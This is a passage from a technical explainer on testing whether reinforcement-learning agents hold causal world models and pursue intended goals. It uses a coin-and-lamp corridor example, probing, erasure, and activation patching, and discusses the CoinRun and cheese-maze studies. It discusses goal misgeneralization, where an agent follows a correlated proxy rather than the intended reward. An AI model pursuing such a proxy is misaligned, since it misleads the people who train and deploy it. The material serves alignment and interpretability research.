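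Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor, and an attempt to step right from a certain tile succeeds with probability 0.8. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, to succeed at most k times in 50 attempts from that tile or to succeed more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. It can't influence the slipping, so it should choose whichever outcome is more probable. As the experimenter raises k, a good agent will switch goals at around k = 40, from which the experimenter can infer a success probability of about 40/50.

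If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the number of subgoals in the sequence. Each attempt counts as two subgoals, and the first action adds another, so 50 attempts make n = 101. With δ = 0.1, the error in the slippery corridor is at most about 0.06. Halving it takes about four times as many attempts. For every transition, the experimenter has to repeat the question with different values of k.

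Long goals are essential to the method, because the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The assumption about failure rates seems less important in practice. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, every agent violated it by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

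This method recovers how the environment moves from one state to the next, but it doesn't generally recover how variables affect one another within the same moment, such as whether moving the lamp would move the coin. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, so coping with new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments.

### Randomness and limited sight

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide between two goals succeeds at least half as often as one that always picks the better goal, yet its choices carry no information. The error bound is also looser, rising from about 0.06 to about 0.10 for the same 50 attempts in the slippery corridor with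 δ = 0.1.

The extension also covers agents that see only part of the environment, or none of it. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit. A blind agent could wander at random until it had made its 50 attempts, and would need to know the slipping probability only for its first action. It could achieve the goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents were penalised for taking too long. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because a blind agent could then be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.

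Cifuentes also finds simpler questions. The goals in the original proof combine a huge number of sequences of successes and failures, but two sequences are enough. In the slippery corridor, an optimal agent would rather bet on seven successes in a row (probability 0.21) than on a single failure (0.20). It would choose the single failure over eight successes in a row (0.17). These two choices show that the success probability is between about 0.797 and 0.812. With this method, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

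### What the theorems leave open

These results are about what an experimenter can calculate from a policy. In the loaded corridor, the agent needs only the rule "walk left if q is more than 0.375". The experimenter needs the equation that turns 0.375 into 0.2, and also has to know the reward function. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This is accurate, but it does not mean that some part of the network represents p. The information might be spread over many weights in a form that no simple probe could read. *General agents contain world models* likewise states that its theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

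Robust networks may use a causal model, since they cannot store a separate answer for each of infinitely many mixtures and a causal model is an obvious compact alternative. This is a reasonable guess, but it is not part of the proof.

A bigger limitation is that the theorems require robustness to all the interventions in the set. Most trained agents cope with some changes and fail under others, and no finite number of tests can establish a regret bound for every mixture of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer interventions to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove which part. High regret also doesn't show that an agent lacks causal knowledge. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun might have had an excellent model of the level but been trying to reach the wall instead of the coin.

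Interventions used to test for causal knowledge have to separate the cause from the correlate, just as crossed inputs do. Suppose that the agent in the loaded corridor, with p = 0.2, wants to reach the lamp. The lamp is lit at the coin's end 95% of the time, so without intervention it is on the left with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. If the experimenter forces both objects to the left together, this agent switches at q = 0.351. An experimenter who assumes that it wants the coin will calculate p = 0.23, which is close to the true figure. The agent's regret never exceeds 0.04 in this series of tests, so it looks like a slightly imprecise coin-seeker. If the experimenter forces only the coin, the agent never switches, and its regret reaches 1 at q = 1.

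### Predicting an agent from its training behaviour

An observer who has seen an agent only in its training environment often wants to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far such predictions are possible. They assume that the agent maximizes expected reward according to an internal causal model, which correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment but not necessarily elsewhere.

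Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They construct two causal models that match the training data perfectly. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, treatment 0 succeeds with probability 0.2 and treatment 1 with probability 0.8. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. An observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

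Sometimes the training data do settle the matter. Suppose that an agent has two options, a and b, a reward of 0 or 1, and no other information to go on, and that someone sets a variable Z to the value z. The observer can be sure that the agent will not choose b if and only if

P_a(Z = z, reward = 1) + P_b(Z = z, reward = 0) > 1,

where P_a and P_b are the probabilities in training when the agent chooses a or b.

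In the original corridor, where the draw is fair, suppose the agent sees neither object but knows that somebody has set the lamp to the left. In 47.5% of training episodes, the lamp was on the left and walking left would have won. Walking right would have lost in those same episodes. Adding the two shares gives 0.95, which is below 1, so the observer cannot rule out a walk to the right. Given the training data, the agent could have a model in which moving the lamp to the left drives the coin to the right. If the lamp had been on the left in 60% of training episodes and just as reliable, the sum would be 1.14, and the observer could rule out a walk to the right. An intervention is easier to predict when it produces a situation that was already common in training.

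Observations from several altered environments narrow the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not what, the observer cannot rule out any of the agent's possible decisions.

All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted a proxy for the intended reward. If the relationship between the two is unknown, the training data do not limit what the agent might prefer in a new environment. They obtain weak limits by assuming that, for every decision and every value of the variable that changes, success by the official measure is usually also success by the agent's own measure. An agent that wants the lamp violates even this assumption, because when the lamp is lit on the left and the agent walks to the coin on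 the right, it succeeds by the official measure but never by its own.

A tester who can run the agent in the altered corridor does not need any of these limits, because they can watch where the agent walks. The limits matter when a test would be dangerous or expensive, or when there are too many possible changes to try. In those cases, the tester lacks information about the agent's internal model, but may be able to get some of it from the network. The weights already determine how the agent will respond when somebody moves the lamp, even though its training behaviour is compatible with several responses.

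Examining an agent's internal states can also reveal knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its method may underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and that a probe might succeed where the method fails. It also warns of a possible circularity in experiments that overwrite a network's internal states. If researchers assume that the behaviour will change consistently, they are assuming robustness under intervention, which already implies a causal model by Richens and Everitt's theorem. This is less of a problem when researchers measure how consistently the behaviour changes instead of assuming that it will.

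## Probing for the cause and for the correlate

When an agent runs past a coin, a probe can help show whether its network registered the coin. In the corridor, the tester runs the agent through many episodes and records its activations at a chosen site in the network. The tester labels each record with the coin's end of the corridor and the lamp's end, both known from setting up the episode. The tester then trains a separate probe to predict each label from the activations and measures its accuracy on held-out episodes.

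### Choices in training a probe

The first layers of an image network usually keep most of the picture, so finding the coin there shows little more than that the coin was on the screen. The last layers may keep only the information used to choose an action, so it is best to probe several layers and report the results for all of them. In the corridor, the records should also come from the start of the episode, before the agent's position reveals which end the coin is at.

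A tester who plans to edit the activations later must read and edit the same quantity. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) points out that this is easy to get wrong in Mamba, a type of network whose blocks output two quantities that have to be added together to get the block's current state, because one of them alone is the state from a block earlier.

The usual probe is linear, which leaves it little scope to work out the answer by itself. It takes a weighted sum of the activations h and turns it into a probability:

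P(coin on the right) = σ(w · h + b).

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A network can also hold information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Suppose the activations contain one number for the lamp (+1 for right, −1 for left) and another for whether the coin and lamp agree (+1 if they do, −1 if they don't). Multiplying the two numbers gives the coin's position, but a linear probe for the coin scores only 50% on crossed inputs. A small nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer of perhaps ten units, can learn the multiplication, which is a reason to train both kinds of probe.

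The probe should be tested on episodes it was not trained on. Neighbouring frames within an episode are almost identical, so a probe tested on other frames from its training episodes could succeed by memorising.

### How the lamp passes for the coin

Suppose the network encodes which end the lamp is at but nothing about the coin. If the tester trains a coin probe on ordinary training episodes, the probe's best rule is to answer "right" whenever the lamp is on the right. This rule is correct in 95% of new ordinary episodes, 50% of crossed episodes, and 0% of episodes where the coin and lamp conflict. The 0% is a useful clue, because a probe with no relevant information would get about half of the conflicting episodes right.

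The same thing happens in reverse when the network encodes only the coin and the tester probes for the lamp. These are the expected accuracies:

| The network encodes | Probe for | Trained on ordinary episodes; tested on ordinary / crossed / conflicting ones | Trained and tested on crossed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the lamp | coin | 95% / 50% / 0% | 50% |
| only the lamp | lamp | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% |
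| only the coin | coin | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% |
| only the coin | lamp | 95% / 50% / 0% | 50% |

Crossed test inputs are enough to show which variable each of these two networks encodes. If a network encodes both variables, the probe's training inputs have to be crossed as well. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on a correlate even when the activations for the intended variable would allow a perfect score. This happens when the correlate also predicts the label in the examples that are hardest to classify.

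Suppose the network's coin signal is ±3 for a bright coin and ±1 for a dim one, and its lamp signal is always ±1. In the training data, dim coins lie only at the lit end, while bright coins sometimes lie at the other end. A probe that uses only the coin signal makes no mistakes, and the closest examples are at a distance of 1 from its decision boundary. A probe that weights the coin and lamp signals equally also makes no mistakes, and it increases that distance to 1.41. Training methods that maximise this distance will therefore produce equal weights, as will ordinary logistic regression if it runs for long enough. When this probe is tested with a dim coin on the right and a lamp on the left, the signals add up to 1 − 1 = 0, so it can't classify the coin's position. The tester might conclude that the network doesn't encode the position of dim coins, although the fault lies in the probe. Crossed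 training inputs would have included such cases, and the best weight for the lamp signal would have been zero.

The tester needs the lamp probe for two reasons. If the coin probe scores 50% on crossed inputs while a lamp probe at the same site scores 100%, a faulty recording probably didn't cause the coin probe's failure. If both probes score 100%, the network encodes both objects, so the coin probe's success is no evidence that the agent follows the coin.

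### What the activations add once the lamp is known

Sometimes the tester has only recordings of ordinary episodes and cannot create crossed inputs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a method for this case. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the activations h, and another on the baseline alone, and subtract the scores:

score(B and h) − score(B).

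With the lamp's position as the baseline, the second probe is right in 95% of ordinary episodes. If the network encodes the coin, the first probe reaches 100%, a gain of 5 points. If it encodes only the lamp, there is no gain. The gain from the coin is 0.29 bits in ordinary episodes and 1 bit in crossed ones. Only episodes where the lamp and the coin disagree help to separate the two networks, and there are about 50 of these among 1,000 recorded episodes.

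Both probes need the baseline as input, because comparing a probe on the activations alone with one on the baseline alone can hide what the activations add. Suppose the activations encoded only whether the coin and lamp agree. A probe on the activations alone would do worse than one on the lamp, so subtracting the lamp probe's score would give a negative result. Yet a nonlinear probe given both the lamp and the activations could recover the coin exactly. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case in the language model RoBERTa. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information that was not already available in the model's input layer lasted much longer.

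*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related check to study what medical images reveal about patients. It scores a probe by its AUROC. In the corridor, this is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random episode with the coin on the right than to one with the coin on the left, with ties counting as half. Knowing only the lamp's position yields 0.95 in ordinary episodes, so a coin probe with a higher AUROC must be using something other than the lamp's position. A lower AUROC does not show that the activations lack information about the coin. The paper also calculates the AUROC separately within each value of the known variable. Among episodes with the lamp on the right, for example, the lamp's position cannot help the probe.

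### Controls for the probe itself

A probe with enough capacity can memorise answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label and trained probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They compared the results with accuracy at identifying parts of speech:

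| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units and training on fewer examples both helped, but dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning the size of the probe by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the probe and the labels together, a total that increases when the probe memorises more.

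A probe can also score well on random labels because of the network rather than the probe itself. If the network clearly encodes the identity of each word, the label assigned to each word is easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. Its prompt-based probe ranked as the least selective on the control task, which contradicted the paper's other tests.

In the corridor, the equivalent control would assign a random end to each of, say, 200 wall patterns. It would catch a probe that memorises walls but not one that relies on the lamp. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a better template for catching reliance on the lamp. Its probes predict whether patching a language model's hidden state will succeed, which depends partly on the state's position in a chain of reasoning. The control shuffles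 the real labels among states at the same position, so position remains equally informative. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

A tester could likewise shuffle the coin labels among episodes with the same lamp position. If the network encodes only the lamp, a probe trained on ordinary episodes scores 95% with real or shuffled labels. If the network encodes only the coin, shuffling lowers the score from 100% to 90.5%. This drop is much easier to detect with crossed inputs, where the score falls from 100% to 50%.

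Two further comparisons show whether training contributed to the result. One is a probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights, since random layers can preserve much of an image. The other is a probe on the raw input. Li and colleagues require this second comparison in their definition of a learned world model, and they warn that input data often contain more than one expects. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of relations such as the one between countries and their capitals.

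If a probe can find the coin in a layer's activations, the network has kept information about the coin's location up to that layer. This does not show that the network learned to locate coins if a linear probe can also find the coin in the corridor's pixels. If a probe succeeds on the pixels and fails on a late layer, the network has lost the information or made it harder to extract.

### Erasing a variable to see whether the agent uses it

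Amnesic probing tries to determine whether the network uses the information present in its activations. The tester removes the information about the coin, lets the network finish its calculation, and checks whether the agent still walks to the coin. One way to remove the information is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance.

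*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this in a single step. It rests on a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the variable. (This is why the linear probe failed in the multiplication example.) Among the linear edits that achieve this, the formula finds the one that changes the activations least:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄).

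Here h̄ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps the part that varies with the coin, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes or the later layers of a network, which are also nonlinear.

Correlated variables cause more serious trouble. If the network encodes only the lamp, its average activations in ordinary episodes still differ between coin positions, so an edit meant to erase information about the coin erases information about the lamp instead. The agent then loses its way, and the tester wrongly concludes that it was using the coin.

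Now suppose that the network encodes both, as two numbers c and s that are +1 for right and −1 for left. In ordinary episodes their correlation is 0.9, and the LEACE formula turns

(c, s) into (0, s − 0.9c).

The coin's number is gone, but the lamp's number has shrunk to a tenth of its size in the 95% of episodes where the coin and lamp agree. If later layers respond only to values beyond 0.5, an agent that follows the lamp will fail in most episodes, which makes it look as if it needed the coin. The remaining number also still encodes the coin's position. When the lamp is on the right, the number is 0.1 if the coin is there too and 1.9 if it is not. If the tester fits the formula on crossed inputs instead, the result is (0, s), which leaves the lamp's number intact.

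He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the data are correlated. In the corridor, an edit that hides the coin from linear probes, both overall and among episodes with the same lamp position, must also remove everything a linear probe can read about the lamp. They found the problem in chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

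Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for INLP. Its first step can already mix the intended variable with the correlate, and enough further steps can destroy all the information in the activations. In their experiments, stronger correlations led INLP to remove more of the information the main task needed, until the classifier was guessing at random. Even a classifier that had not used the erased variable either lost accuracy or started to use it. A drop in performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the variable, unless the tester has fitted the eraser on crossed inputs and checked that the correlate survived.

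Erasure can also remove too little. Jiang examined the common shortcut of deleting only the direction that one probe found. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy (in one network, 98.7% before and 98.8% after). The network had other copies of the information, so neither a large drop in task performance nor the absence of one showed whether it needed the variable.

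Jiang addresses this by applying INLP until probes fail, then comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained networks, full erasure reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. Probes worked best several blocks after the layers where deleting a single direction did the most damage, so the network does not necessarily rely on the variable at the layer where it is easiest to read.

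### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. An edit is complete if it fully changes the intended variable, and selective if it leaves other variables alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to mean the difference between a probe's real and control scores.) Since nobody can inspect what the activations encode, Canby and colleagues use separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two variables are independent, for the same reason that the corridor needs crossed inputs.

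Suppose a tester edits the activations to move the coin from right to left, and the validation probe then gives "left" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is one minus the distance from the target probability of 1, so it is 0.9. If the edit also lowers the lamp probe's probability for "right" from 0.95 to 0.55, that is an unwanted change of 0.4 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is 1 − 0.4/0.95 = 0.58. Canby and colleagues' reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.70 here. It prevents an edit that does nothing from scoring well on selectivity alone.

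They tested six methods on the language model BERT, which had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The verb must agree in number with the subject ("boy"), while the number of the nearer noun ("keys") is a possible correlate. The table gives each method's results in the last layer, at the strength that made the method most reliable. Two other nonlinear methods had results close to those of FGSM.

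| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets the opposite value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets the opposite value, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the variable, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the variable, linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits tended to have a greater effect on BERT's choice of verb.

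INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, so the large difference between them probably arises because INLP removes a value while AlterRep replaces it. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probes had not been trained on such activations, which may have lowered the completeness scores. The corridor has the same problem. The coin is always at one end or the other, so a state for "coin nowhere" never occurs naturally, while a state for "coin on the left" occurs in half of all episodes.

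Selectivity also matters in learned simulators. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) edited the internal state of a network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. Edits to an object's velocity passed the paper's checks for specific effects, but edits to its position did not.

### Is the coin represented in CoinRun agents?

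The agent's behaviour in CoinRun doesn't show whether its network represents the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent might have collected more coins only because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues looked at their agent's estimate of future reward in 950 images and found that a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. This result covers only one output of the network, and earlier layers could still represent the coin.

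Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came closer to testing the representation. They wanted an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end to ask for help when the coin was elsewhere. Their expert was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. They trained a helper on such levels to decide, at each step, whether to use the first agent's action or ask the expert. One version of the helper received the raw image, and another received the features from the first agent's penultimate layer.

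The helper reading the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The helper reading the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second helper tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

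This evidence is indirect. The helper's training rewarded it for getting the agent to the coin, not for reporting the coin. Asking near ledges was an excellent way to get the agent there, so the helper may have had little use for a coin signal even if one existed. Both helpers did better than the expert playing alone. The difference between 6.1% and 13.4% also means that the features contain something associated with the coin's presence or absence. Ledges are a plausible explanation, but the two percentages cannot confirm it. The helper also read only one late layer. The results do make it less likely that the coin is prominent in that layer, since a clear coin signal would have been useful to the helper.

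A direct test would be to train probes for the coin and for the wall at every layer, using images in which each object appears with and without the other. Probes trained on the pixels and on an untrained network would serve as baselines.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues. It studied a different CoinRun network and grouped the activations in the third of its five convolutional layers into features, one of which responded to coins. When a curved yellow-brown shape appeared in the background beside a wall, the network treated it as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

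But in the levels that Hilton and colleagues used, the coin was always at the end. A feature that responds to "coin beside a wall" would look the same in their examples as one that responds to coins anywhere, and the shape mistaken for a coin was beside a wall too. This is the same problem as in the corridor, where the correlation held 95% of the time, except that here there were no exceptions. Both studies may also be right about the layers they examined, since a network can detect an object in a middle layer and discard that information before the final one.

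Hilton and colleagues tested whether their network used some of its features. They edited the weights to blind it to buzzsaws, and the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws invisible in the game raised that share to 32.20%, so the network had other ways of detecting them. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for the coin.

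## Activation patching with crossed inputs

Activation patching replaces information in a network instead of erasing it. The tester copies activations from a run with the coin on the left into a run with the coin on the right, and checks whether the agent turns round.

### The procedure

The tester first needs an output measure that can register partial changes. Before choosing an action, a network gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In the corridor, a suitable measure is the logit difference

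D = logit(left) − logit(right).

An agent that walks right 99% of the time has D = −4.6, and one that walks left 99% of the time has D = 4.6. A test then has five steps:

1. Run the agent with the coin and lamp on the right, and record the output. This is the base run, with D = −4.6.
2. Run it with both on the left, and save its activations. This is the source run, with D = 4.6.
3. Repeat the base run, but overwrite the activations at the chosen site with the saved ones, and let the later layers finish the calculation. Suppose that this gives D = 2.3.
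4. Calculate the size of the effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other sites. This is called a sweep.

The usual formula for step 4 is

effect = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base),

which here gives (2.3 + 4.6) / (4.6 + 4.6) = 0.75. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference in this way, so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's output.

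Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting a sweep with large sites and moving on to smaller ones. But if a network's layers form a single chain, replacing a whole layer always gives an effect of 1, because the later layers receive nothing else. A sweep over such a network has to use parts of layers, such as single channels. (The site can also be a direction or subspace that a learning algorithm finds.)

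The choice of measure affects the results. Raising D by 2 adds 6 percentage points to the probability of walking left if D starts at −4.6, but 46 points if it starts at −1. Counting only whether the agent turns round is cruder still, because it can miss sites that each contribute to the turn but may not be enough to cause it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can mislead when a patch only damages the network. If the damage leaves the agent equally likely to walk either way, then D = 0 and the effect is 0.5, as if the patch had partly worked. The tester can catch this by checking whether the logit for "left" rose or the logit for "right" merely fell.

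Patching in both directions is also worthwhile, because testing only one can miss channels that carry the coin's position. Suppose two channels each carry it, and the next layer sends the agent left if either indicates "left". Patching "left" into one channel makes a rightward agent go left, but patching "right" into one channel of a leftward agent does nothing, because the other channel still indicates "left". These results would be reversed if the next layer needed both channels to indicate "left".

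### Replacing activations and removing them

Ablation overwrites a site with zeros or with its average value. It can show that the agent needs the site, but not what the site carries. For example, a channel might hold a constant value of 5 that later layers need to produce any movement. Zeroing this channel would stop the agent, but patching it would have no effect because the value is the same in the base and source runs.

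Patching traces only the difference between two inputs, so the tester can choose what to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help find the parts that deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the prompt help find the parts that store the language. Zeroing activations could disrupt either set of parts, and it can also put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, suggests zeroing when no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

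A third option is resampling, in which the tester takes replacement activations from a random run that shares some feature with the base run. If a site carries only the coin's position, activations from any other episode with the coin at the same end should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, whatever the walls look like. If the agent changes direction, the site must carry something else that affects its behaviour.

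### Moving one object at a time

The source run in the five-step example had both objects on the left, so it cannot separate the two hypotheses about the agent. The tester needs sources in which only one object has moved. These are the results of patching into a base run with both objects on the right:

| Source run | Agent follows the coin, site carries the coin | Agent follows the lamp, site carries the lamp | Agent follows the lamp, site carries both |
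|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the left | turns round | turns round | turns round |
| Only the coin on the left | turns round | no change | no change |
| Only the lamp on the left | no change | turns round | turns round |

When the source differs only in the coin's position, patching turns the agent round only if the site carries that position and the agent uses it. The last two columns are identical, so patching does not show whether the site also carries a coin signal that the agent ignores, but a probe trained on crossed inputs can. A lack of effect at one site does not prove that the agent ignores the coin, because the network may also encode the coin's position elsewhere.

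The usual formula fails for these sources. If an agent follows only the lamp, moving the coin doesn't change its output, so D = −4.6 in both the base and source runs and the formula divides by zero. A denominator close to zero inflates small changes. If moving the coin changes D by 0.01 and a patch changes it by 0.05, the formula gives an effect of 5. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which uses the same formula to study how models read bar charts, reports that none of its denominators was smaller than a millionth. That check rules out division by zero but not a denominator of 0.01.

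The solution is to divide by the total effect of moving both objects:

coin effect = (D_patched − D_RR) / (D_LL − D_RR),

where D_RR and D_LL are the unpatched outputs with both objects on the right and both on the left, and the source differs from the base only in the coin's position. The lamp effect has the same denominator, with a source in which only the lamp has moved. The disturbance of 0.05 then gives an effect of about 0.005. If the total effect is itself close to zero, the agent probably follows neither object, which the tester should already have noticed from its behaviour.

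This version also makes the two effects comparable. Take the earlier agent that mostly followed the lamp, walking right in 80% of episodes when only the lamp was on the right and in 20% when only the coin was. Suppose a site carries everything this agent uses about both objects. Patching in a moved coin raises D from −4.6 to −1.4, and patching in a moved lamp raises it to 1.4. The coin effect is 3.2/9.2 = 0.35 and the lamp effect is 6.0/9.2 = 0.65. The usual formula would give 1 for both, because it measures how much of each object's own influence passes through the site. That is useful for locating a signal, but it does not show which object matters more. (With probabilities instead of logits, the effects would be 0.19 and 0.81.)

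The two effects need not add up to 1. For example, an agent might walk left only if both the coin and the lamp are on the left. Moving either one alone then has no effect if both start on the right, but turns the agent around if both start on the left. The full design therefore uses each of the four cells as a base and the other three as sources, for twelve patches per site.

Even with a coin effect of 1, the site could be carrying either the coin's position or the decision to walk left, because both change with the coin and affect where the agent goes. In an agent that follows the coin, the last layer will pass the test even if it contains only the chosen action.

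### The cheese-tracking channels

The maze network of Mini and colleagues is the closest real case to the corridor. The cheese corresponds to the coin, and the top right-hand corner to the lamp. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it trained in mazes where the cheese was in the top right-hand 5 × 5 squares. In mazes with the cheese outside that region, the researchers looked for a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 such mazes. It succeeded more often when the cheese was close to the decision square, and straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps.

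The eleven cheese-tracking channels are in a layer of 128, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers identified the eleven by eye, from positive values that moved with the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. At decision squares in 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

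The second figure is the control, and it should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position. Source mazes also differ from the base maze in their walls, and the channels evidently have some influence through features other than the cheese's position, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge. The 29-point difference is still good evidence that the network uses the cheese's position from these channels.

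The 40% is harder to interpret as a measure of how much the network relies on them. Even moving the actual cheese would not change the agent's choice in every maze, because the new position may lie along the same path, or the agent may go to the corner anyway. A suitable denominator would be the share of mazes in which moving the cheese itself changes the most probable action. If that share were 50%, then 40% would be a large effect.

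The figure also counts any change of action, including changes that take the agent away from the source's cheese. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, shows why the direction of the change matters. It replaced a robot model's internal representation of the near future with one from a run with a different target. The commands to the joints changed, but on average they moved only 0.56 millimetres closer to the new target relative to the old one, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.30, so the experiment did not establish that the patch had transferred the goal.

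In the mazes, the patched agent often went in the right direction. In the researchers' examples, it went to the source's cheese location when that was near the top right-hand corner. When the source's cheese was in the bottom right-hand corner, the agent usually went to the top right instead. A successful transfer would produce roughly this second result, because the unpatched network also often ignores cheese that is far from where it was in training. The tester should therefore compare the patched agent with an unpatched agent that sees cheese in the new place, not with one that always reaches it.

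A second measurement was less impressive. It averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the eleven tracking channels, as expected, but the effect was small. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They point out that the average could reflect either many tiny changes or a few important ones. Most squares in a maze do not require a choice between the cheese and the corner, so a large effect at the decision square can barely change the average.

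### Steering with a single activation

The researchers also set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 by hand, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square of the maze. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each step along the shortest path to the target. They then took the geometric mean, so that long paths would not score lower just for having more steps. A two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

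The edits gave only partial control. Targets far from the route to the top right-hand corner were harder to reach, and some edits failed completely. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not identify. This fits the modest resampling results, since the unpatched mechanisms would still have carried the cheese's original position.

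The study's closest equivalent to moving only the lamp was an edit to the whole layer. The researchers changed a maze so that the agent could reach a higher point at the top right, then subtracted the layer's activations for the original maze from those for the changed one. Adding this difference to the activations in other runs made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. The network therefore responds to information about the corner in this layer, but an edit to all 128 channels does not show which of them carry it.

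### Misgeneralization in the last layers

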